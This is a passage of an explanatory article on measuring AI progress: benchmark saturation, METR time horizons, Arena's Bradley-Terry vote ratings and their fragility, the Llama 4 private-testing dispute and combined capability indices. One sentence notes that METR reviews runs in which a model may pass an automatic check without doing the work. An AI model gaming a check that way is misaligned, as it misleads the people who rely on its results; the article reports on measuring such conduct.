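# Measuring AI capability progress with leaderboards, benchmarks and doubling-time estimates

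## What benchmarks, leaderboards and doubling times are

Researchers measure AI progress by giving successive models the same tests and tracking their scores over time. The models are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which read and write text and increasingly operate computers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by one or more scores, updated as new models come out. The frontier is the best score that any model has reached by a given date, and most claims about the speed of AI progress are about how fast some frontier moves. That speed is often given as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double.

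### From a task to a score

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do on their own. One of its tasks is to write custom graphics-chip code that speeds up a Python program for testing trades on past data, without changing what the program does. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that human programmers need about eight hours for it. A model gets the same instructions, plus a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again until it finishes or reaches a limit. An automatic check then tests whether the result works.

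The same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR therefore runs each task six times, and its staff review suspicious runs in which the model may have passed the check without doing the work, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If four of six runs pass, the model's success rate on the task is 67%. On most benchmarks, the score is the average of these success rates across all tasks.

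Many benchmarks are simpler than this. MMLU, published in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law, and random guessing earns 25%. FrontierCode 2.0 is stricter. It has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, according to the announcement of version 5 of the Intelligence Index by Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently. A score of 46% on FrontierCode is therefore not comparable to a score of 46% on MMLU.

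Scores also carry sampling error. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of the score is about √(s(1 − s)/n). Artificial Analysis uses a set of 40 research-level physics questions on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. By the formula each score has a standard error of 7 to 8 points, and the 11-point gap is hardly larger than its own standard error. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions the error of a score near 70% shrinks to about 1.5 points. (The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a larger pool. A comparison question by question would remove some of the noise, since both models faced the same 40.)

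### Why benchmarks wear out

When MMLU appeared, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. According to Lee, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, and then AI companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, so the remaining differences could be noise. MMLU had reached saturation, which means the best models scored too high for the benchmark to separate them.

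Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, says benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate. No single benchmark can cover a longer period, because each one registers progress only while the difficulty of its tasks is near the ability of the best models. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. GSM8K could register almost no further improvement, and the mock AIME could not yet distinguish GPT-4 from much weaker models, because all of them scored near zero. By August 2025 GPT-5 had scored 91% on the mock AIME, which was then close to saturation, and 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems.

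More recent tests have also saturated or come close. A participant in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* observes that FrontierMath was approaching saturation within one or two years, even though its makers had tried to make it last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted unusually long, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* declared it clearly saturated in May 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, describes tests that were meant to stay hard for years but saturated in months.

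*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest systematic study of benchmark saturation, examined 60 text benchmarks. It compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on each benchmark with the statistical error of that gap, and found 29 of the 60 highly saturated. That count depends heavily on how the error is calculated. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the paper replaced the number of questions with its square root, which inflates the error. On a 1,000-question benchmark with leaders near 90%, this rule counts any gap below about 4.5 points as high saturation, whereas the ordinary formula would set the threshold below one point. Under the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The saturation index also takes the best observed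 score as the ceiling, so a test on which all models are stuck at 30% can look as saturated as one they have mastered.

In the same study, a benchmark's age and having few questions predicted saturation most consistently in an analysis of all factors together. The simple trend with age was weak: 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five. A likely mechanism is that developers keep tuning their models to the same fixed questions. Test questions can also leak into training data. However, benchmarks with secret questions resisted saturation no better than public ones, though this finding rests on only four secret benchmarks.

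Publishers respond by replacing the parts of a test that no longer distinguish between models. The 40 physics questions above were originally 70, but Artificial Analysis removed the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. Such changes keep a test informative, but they make scores from before and after the change hard to compare. When the firm moved its Intelligence Index from version 4.3 to version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Much of a jump like that can come from changes to the test rather than to the models.

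### Four kinds of measure

Tracking progress over several years requires a measure that outlasts any single benchmark. Four kinds are in wide use. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects votes from users who compare two anonymous answers, and uses a statistical model to turn the votes into ratings. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can handle, measured by how long the task takes a human. Price series track the price of a fixed level of performance over time.

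| Measure | What it records | Unit | Main publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking from votes | Which of two answers users prefer | Rating points | Arena |
| Combined index | Results on many benchmarks together | Index points | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis |
| Time horizon | Human working time for tasks at which a model is predicted to succeed, usually half the time | Minutes or hours | METR |
| Price of fixed performance | The lowest price at which some model reaches a given score | Dollars per million tokens, or per benchmark run | Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis |

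### Tokens and what they cost

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Providers charge a token price per million tokens, which is usually lower for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes. The bill for a task or a whole benchmark is the number of tokens used times the token price.

The price per token and the cost of answering a question can move in opposite directions, especially with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. In a hypothetical case, an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 500 tokens to answer a question, which comes to half a cent. A reasoning model costs $2 per million but uses 20,000 tokens, which comes to four cents. Its token price is a fifth of the older model's, but its answer costs eight times as much. Whether AI has become cheaper depends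 on which measure is used and on whether the older model could have answered the question at all.

A single model's cost per task can vary because many models now have an effort setting that controls how much they work before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, for $10.04. Costs can also differ widely between models with similar scores. GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5's best result for $1.27 per task.

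### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose a quantity grows by the same factor every year. Its logarithm then rises in a straight line, which is why charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic axis. If the natural logarithm rises by b per year, the quantity grows by a factor of e^b each year, and it has doubled once b times the elapsed time equals ln 2, or about 0.693. Hence

doubling time in years = ln 2 / b.

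For a quantity that falls, b is negative, and the same formula gives the halving time once the minus sign is dropped from the result. If a price falls 40-fold a year, its natural logarithm drops by ln 40, or 3.69, a year, so the halving time is 0.693/3.69, or 0.188 years, about 69 days. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in a year. A doubling time of 7 months means 12/7, or 1.71, doublings a year, and 2 to the power 1.71 is 3.3.

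| Doubling or halving time | Change per year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles in 7 months | × 3.3 | METR's long-run time-horizon trend, 2019 to 2025 |
| Doubles in 131 days | × 6.9 | METR's trend since 2023, on its newer task suite |
| Doubles in 3.6 months | × 10 | METR's trend since 2024, on its older task suite |
| Halves in 69 days | ÷ 40 | A price that falls 40-fold a year |

The three trends come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which also shows how easily the conversions mislead. The long-run doubling time is 196 days, or about 6.4 months, which METR rounds to 7. The unrounded value gives growth of 3.6 times a year. For the period since 2023, METR's newer tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, but it is the doubling time that fell by about 20%. The same change raises the growth rate b by 26% and the yearly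 growth factor from 4.6 to 6.9.

A measure in points has no meaningful doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives the growth of the computing power used to train leading models as 5 times a year, which is equivalent to a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. For the ECI, it gives only a rate of 14 points a year, because the zero of the index is arbitrary. A rise from 150 to 164 is 9%, and growth at that rate would double the score in about eight years. Subtracting 100 from every model's score would leave the distances between models unchanged, but the same rise would then be from 50 to 64, or 28%, which implies a doubling time of under three years. Arena ratings also have an arbitrary zero. Progress on either measure can be stated in points per year, but the same rate may not mean the same thing at the top of the scale as at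 the bottom.

Forecasters convert index points into a doubling time by assuming a link between points and something that can double, such as the length of tasks. That assumption is open to dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from ECI scores with figures from inside two AI companies, at an 80% success rate. The projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may exist because real work inside a company is messier than METR's self-contained tasks, rather than because of the conversion. But any error in the assumed link also makes the doubling time wrong.

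### Who uses the rates

Forecasters extend doubling-time trends into the future. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative but warned that METR's new estimate was very noisy.

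AI companies also use the scores to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous in some respect. This requires a test that the model fails, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes how such tests are becoming scarce. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A company can use a growth rate to estimate how long its current tests will remain useful.

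Governments rely on benchmarks too. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on their saturation study, point to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers the classification of the most capable general-purpose models, and to the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI has proposed using capability scores to detect when AI begins to speed up its own development. In simulated data, it could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Price trends matter to buyers because a company that expects the price of the performance it needs to halve every few months has little reason to sign a long contract at today's price.

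A factor-of-two error in any doubling-time estimate is serious, because halving the doubling time squares the growth over the same period. A time horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 35-fold in three years, while one that doubles every 3.5 months grows about 1,250-fold. Starting from five hours, the slower trend reaches tasks that take a full working year (2,000 hours) after about five years, and the faster one after about two and a half.

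## Crowdsourced rankings built from users' votes

Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous AI models, began in 2023 as an academic project and is now a company. On 22 November 2026, its main leaderboard, which covers text, ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Users bring new prompts every day, so there is no fixed set of questions that could leak or become too easy. However, the ratings measure which answers people prefer, and a model can get much better at difficult tasks without writing answers that people like more.

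### Collecting the votes

On Arena, a user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Users can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena leaves those votes out of its rankings.

Arena also discards some anonymous votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two filters that the company tightened in July 2025. One limits repeated copies of the most common prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which users tried to get a model to reveal its identity, which account for under 4%. Since September 2025, a third filter has removed people whose votes look arbitrary.

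In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from ordinary chats with a single model, 10% of which it turns into a comparison partway through. These votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same maker as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the ratings.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would flatter a model that mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a single rating and assumes that only the difference between two ratings affects who wins. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, then

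P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(Ra - Rb)/400)).

For a 100-point lead the power of ten is 10^(-0.25), or 0.562, and the probability is 1/1.562, or 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 1.01 to 1 |
| 11 | 51.6% | 1.07 to 1 |
| 41 | 55.9% | 1.27 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 120 | 66.6% | 2 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

A computer finds the ratings by searching for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. It fits all models at once, so two models can get comparable ratings even if no user has voted between them. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the ratings imply that A would beat C 76% of the time. Fitting all models at once also means that a vote between B and C can change A's rating slightly.

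How Arena treats ties affects the scale. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that Arena enters each decisive vote as two wins for the same model and each tie as one win for each model. A 64% share of the votes therefore includes ties as half wins. Arena also publishes a version of the text board without ties. In mid-November 2026 the top model's rating was 1,550 on that version and 1,526 on the standard one, and its lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 36 points instead of 29.

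People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the system used in chess. Arena did use Elo at first, updating two models' ratings after every vote. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it switched to the Bradley-Terry model for better statistical estimates. One advantage is that the order of the votes no longer matters. The ratings still look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000, which it describes as purely cosmetic. Huang and colleagues report that Arena also shifted the whole scale so that one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 1,114.

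### Margins of error and ranks

Each rating has a margin of error that depends mainly on the number of votes. For a model facing opponents of similar strength, the formula above implies a 95% margin of about 680/√n points after n votes. That gives 10 points for 4,273 votes and 5 points for 20,779, which matches the margins Arena publishes. (The match also settles an ambiguity. Some descriptions of the method use the natural exponential in place of powers of ten, and on that scale the margins would be 2.3 times as wide.)

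Arena lists models in order of rating and gives each one a rank spread, which is the range of places it could plausibly hold. Arena computes the best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of models whose upper limit exceeds the model's lower limit. Arena gave these figures for the text board in mid-November 2026:

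| Rank | Model | Maker | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1,504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 23 | Highest-rated OpenAI model | OpenAI | 1,485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13–34 |
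| 90 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1,445 ± 2 | 124,742 | 79–102 |
| 254 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 1,327 ± 4 | 39,386 | 243–270 |

No model had a secure first place. Google's two leading models were 4 points apart, less than half of Carbon's own margin. About a week later the gap was 7 points, which corresponds to winning 51% of votes. Ratings of new models can move quickly. Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Neon at 1,518 on 18 November, and four days later the board listed it at 1,512, under a different effort setting.

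A model can do better than another on hard problems and still rank far below it in users' votes. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the research-level physics questions described in the previous section, but it was at least 19 places lower on Arena's text board, where no OpenAI model ranked above 23rd. The ratings were much closer than the ranks suggest. Opus 5.5 led the best OpenAI model by 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between the two.

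### Separate boards

Besides its text board, Arena (2026) has boards for web search, images, video, documents and web development. It also divides the text votes by the subject of the prompt. The software and IT services category had about 3.1 million votes, and Gemini 4 Carbon led it by one point. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert board that uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, because hard prompts separate models more sharply. Its newer boards for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) also use signs of success or failure in a session, such as retries and downloads of the finished files.

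Narrower boards get fewer votes. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) includes a small category from December 2025 with 51,497 votes spread over 176 models. The leader had 377 votes, a margin of 33 points and a rank spread from 1 to 23, so an announcement that a model "tops" such a board means very little.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Users tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, whether or not the content is better. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, introduced an adjustment for this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how it works. The statistical model gets extra terms for the difference between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, the term is

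(length of A - length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

A 520-token answer is treated as about the same length as a 500-token one, while a 40-token answer is treated as much longer than a 20-token one. The fit estimates how strongly each feature attracts votes, and the models' ratings reflect the voting patterns that the features don't explain.

Answer length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS first normalised each feature, which usually means dividing by its standard deviation. If so, an answer one standard deviation longer had 28% better odds of winning, worth about 43 points. In November 2026, 41 points separated first place from 23rd.

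The adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the method finds only correlations. If a model writes a longer answer because it explains its reasoning, the adjustment removes some real quality along with the padding. Elements of style that nobody has measured still affect the ratings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone. The effects vary with the type of request, which is why Arena made unadjusted ratings the default on its search board in August 2025.

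Scale AI, a data company, set up a rival ranking in 2025 that also uses the Bradley-Terry model. It adjusts for length and formatting and, unlike LMSYS's original method, for how long an answer takes to load. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat first that September. A few weeks later, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led Arena. First place therefore depends on more than the models. Because the two sites differ in both their users and their adjustments, the disagreement does not show which ranking is better.

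### What a growth rate means on this scale

The odds that one Arena model beats another depend only on the difference between their ratings, and they double with every additional 120.4 points (400 × log10(2)). Arena ratings have no meaningful doubling time themselves, but a rise in the top rating can be converted into a doubling time for the odds that the best current model beats a fixed older one.

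In October 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led the text board with 1,451 points, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 in late November 2026, a rise of 76 points in about 13 months, or 70 points a year. A gain of 120.4 points doubles a model's odds of winning a vote against a given opponent, so the doubling time at that rate is 1.7 years, or about 21 months. Carbon's margin of error of about 10 points alone widens the estimate to 18 to 24 months.

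The result also depends on when Arena computed the older rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating had fallen to 1,445 by November 2026. On the current board, the rise was about 82 points and the doubling time about 19 months. Excluding ties would shorten the doubling time further, because leads near the top of the board are about a fifth larger without them.

None of these figures is a doubling time for ability, partly because every rating depends on the other models in the pool and on what users ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Prompts about mathematics and programming also became more common. A model that is good at Russian could gain points from such a shift in language without changing.

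A second reason is that users can reward an improvement only when they notice it. Suppose every prompt has a right answer, users always recognise it, and they choose at random when both models are right or both are wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, a model that is right 75% of the time gets 62.5% of the votes against one that is right 50% of the time, a lead of 89 points. A model that is right 99% of the time gets only 50.5% against one that is right 98% of the time, a lead of 3.5 points. Both improvements halve the number of errors. Progress in points on easy prompts therefore slows as models approach perfection, even if they keep improving at the same pace on harder work. The slowdown is worse with real users because they often cannot tell which of two expert-sounding answers is correct.

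Two scores on the late-2026 board may reflect this. On 22 November, Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena added in February, had 1,503 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, added in November, had 1,502. Perhaps users cannot see the newer model's improvements in everyday chat, or perhaps they like its style less. The votes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Llama 4 and the private tests

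Companies have strong reasons to tune models for Arena, and Meta caused a scandal by doing so in April 2025. When it released its Llama 4 models, it advertised a rating near the top of the board for one of them, Maverick. But Arena's users had rated a special version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", not the one that people could download. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the board and changed its rules. As the table above shows, the downloadable version now ranks 254th.

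*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared soon afterwards and made a broader complaint. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they began the study because one of those models seemed to get few votes. They combined several datasets totalling about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were secretly testing, they also collected 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' responses about their identity.

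Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could test many variants, publish the best one's score and keep the others secret.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that a few companies received most of the data. Companies that connect their own models to Arena see every prompt those models receive, so each extra variant brings them more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. By the paper's estimate, Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. A Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily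 figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

### Weighing Arena's reply

Arena answered *The Leaderboard Illusion* point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The most important dispute is about how much a company gains by choosing the best of many variants. The paper's figures are inconsistent. A summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the result depended on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

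Both sides can be right, because a variant can come out ahead through luck or because users prefer it. After 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and luck alone will make the highest of 50 such ratings too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. That is close to Arena's figure. The excess halves after another 3,000 votes and eventually disappears, so the reply is convincing about the effect of luck.

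But companies test different variants, not 50 copies of the same model. If 27 variants truly differ in appeal with a standard deviation of, say, 15 points, the best will be about 30 points above their average, and further votes will not remove that gain. Arena regards this as a benefit because the test has helped a company find the model that people like most, and The Decoder reports that Arena's first public response made the same argument. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but it distorts comparisons between companies, since one that tried 27 variants has an advantage over an equally capable one that tried a single model. Estimates of growth would also be too high if companies tested more variants each year.

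Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference, though a single pair cannot show how large such differences usually are.

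The study's training experiment supports a narrower claim than readers might infer from its headline number. Singh and colleagues trained a small model three times, varying only the share of Arena data in the training set. They then compared the three versions with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
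|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's "112%" gain. Arena correctly pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test on which another AI model picks the winner, so the figure does not directly measure ratings from human votes. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings, but a correlation across existing models does not show that a model trained for one would gain equally on the other. Still, the experiment shows that training on Arena-style prompts can greatly improve answers to such prompts without improving general knowledge, as measured by MMLU. Repeated prompts may increase the effect. Of the raw prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

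The paper and Arena give similar figures for the share of data that went to open models. Arena objected that the paper put this share at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's separate figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. Neither total changes the finding that Google and OpenAI together received about as much data as all 124 open models. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. This explains the imbalance, but the providers of those models still have an advantage in training data.

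The paper also called private testing an unstated policy. Arena replied that its rules had covered it since March 2024. The rules published by LMSYS (2024) allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously, see the results privately and withdraw. They gave steps for testing one model but included no statement that a company could test dozens at once. Arena partly conceded the point by promising to state this explicitly in future. It also said that any company could submit as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check whether smaller laboratories knew about the option.

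Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In their data this happened to 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly small difference. Arena's reply promised clearer rules on retiring models but did not dispute the paper's count. The researchers' stronger argument is that retiring models can distort the ranking when users' tasks change. They simulated four models as users gradually moved from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, because its old results no longer described how it would do on the new tasks. The simulation used extreme assumptions, such as a model that wins 90% of its matches against another on the first kind of task and 20% on the second, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

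### What Arena has changed

Arena has since revised several of the practices in dispute. It already corrected for models' unequal exposure by giving less weight to votes from pairings that appear often, and it improved this method in July 2025. It now publishes a list of retired models. Its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, state openly that companies may test multiple variants before release. If a model's votes come from an anonymous test, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes after release. An earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, used a similar label only when more than 10 variants were tested.

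The rules also address what happened with Llama 4. A company can now get a rating shortly before a model's general release only if it confirms in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) included this condition by April 2026. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the board until users have rated the public version.

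Arena has not followed two of the main recommendations in Singh and colleagues' paper, which were to publish the score of every variant and to set a public limit, for example three variants at a time. It still reports private results only to the company, and the only limit is the capacity of its system. Arena has also made luck more important by requiring fewer votes. In 2025 it normally tested a public model until it had 3,000 votes, while the current minimum is 1,000, though most models get more. The gain from luck is about 1.7 times as large with 1,000 votes as with 3,000, so Arena's 11 points would become 19. Arena warns readers about this with a "preliminary" label but does not correct the score.

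### How few votes can change the top

Huang and colleagues studied a weakness that requires no private testing or cheating by asking how many votes they would have to delete to change a ranking's leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed all ratings exactly. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but the exact recomputation confirms any change in order that it reports.

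Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to an earlier version, GPT-4-1106-preview. In both deleted votes, the earlier version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on the rankings because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them a very low probability.

| Ranking | Votes or games deleted | Total | Share |
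|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, images | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball figure suggests that the rankings are fragile mostly because competition is close, rather than because of anything specific to AI. Two models with nearly equal ratings will swap places after almost any small change in the data. MT-bench, an older test with 80 prepared questions, was much less fragile. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its expert judges and carefully designed questions, but it also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider. Margins of error don't fully solve the problem, since in some cases Arena's intervals showed a clear leader and deleting a few votes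 still produced a tie.

Deliberately casting a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks, according to Huang and colleagues' summary of work by Min and colleagues. Careless votes can also affect rankings. In another study that Huang and colleagues cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

The top of the current board is not much more robust. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes and led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points. The board had more than 9 million votes in total, but by a rough calculation that ignores ties and weighting, deleting about 55 of Carbon's wins would have put Argon first. The 82-point gap between Carbon and Gemini 2.5 Pro is about eight times Carbon's margin of error, and deleting that few votes could not erase it.

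## Indices that combine many benchmarks into one score

Combined indices condense benchmark results, rather than users' votes, into one number per model. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from a statistical model that jointly estimates benchmark difficulty and AI model capability. The average is easier to understand and works well for comparing current models, but scores from before and after a change in its component benchmarks aren't comparable. The ECI can cover several years of progress, but it needs stronger assumptions about what a score means.

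### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which has been current since November 2026. Each of the index's four categories makes up a quarter of the total score.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
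| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows at the command line | 15% |
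| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions (10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 very hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Artificial Analysis calculates a model's index by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results. When version 5 came out in October, the firm reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode, 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 61% on CritPt and 68% on HLE-Diamond. Those scores added 6.9, 8.9, 6.1 and 6.8 points to its index, respectively. Together, the four tests carry half the weight and contributed 28.7 of the model's 58 points.

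AA-Briefcase produces a rating rather than a percentage. Part of its grading compares two models' work, much as Arena does, but with AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in place of users. The firm converts the rating R into a score of (R - 500)/2000, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating at 1,812, which becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its index. The firm chose the 500 and the 2,000. If it divided by 1,500 instead, the same rating would add 13.1 points.

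An index's creators also choose its weights, and first place can depend on them. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point overall and by 4 points on both FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond, but trailed by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Judging by the rounded scores, moving about 13 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would have erased its lead. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

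### What new versions do to old scores

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index in 2026. None of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 was still there in the same form by October. The highest score among publicly available models moved as follows:

| Date | Version | Leading available model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| 16 June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 |
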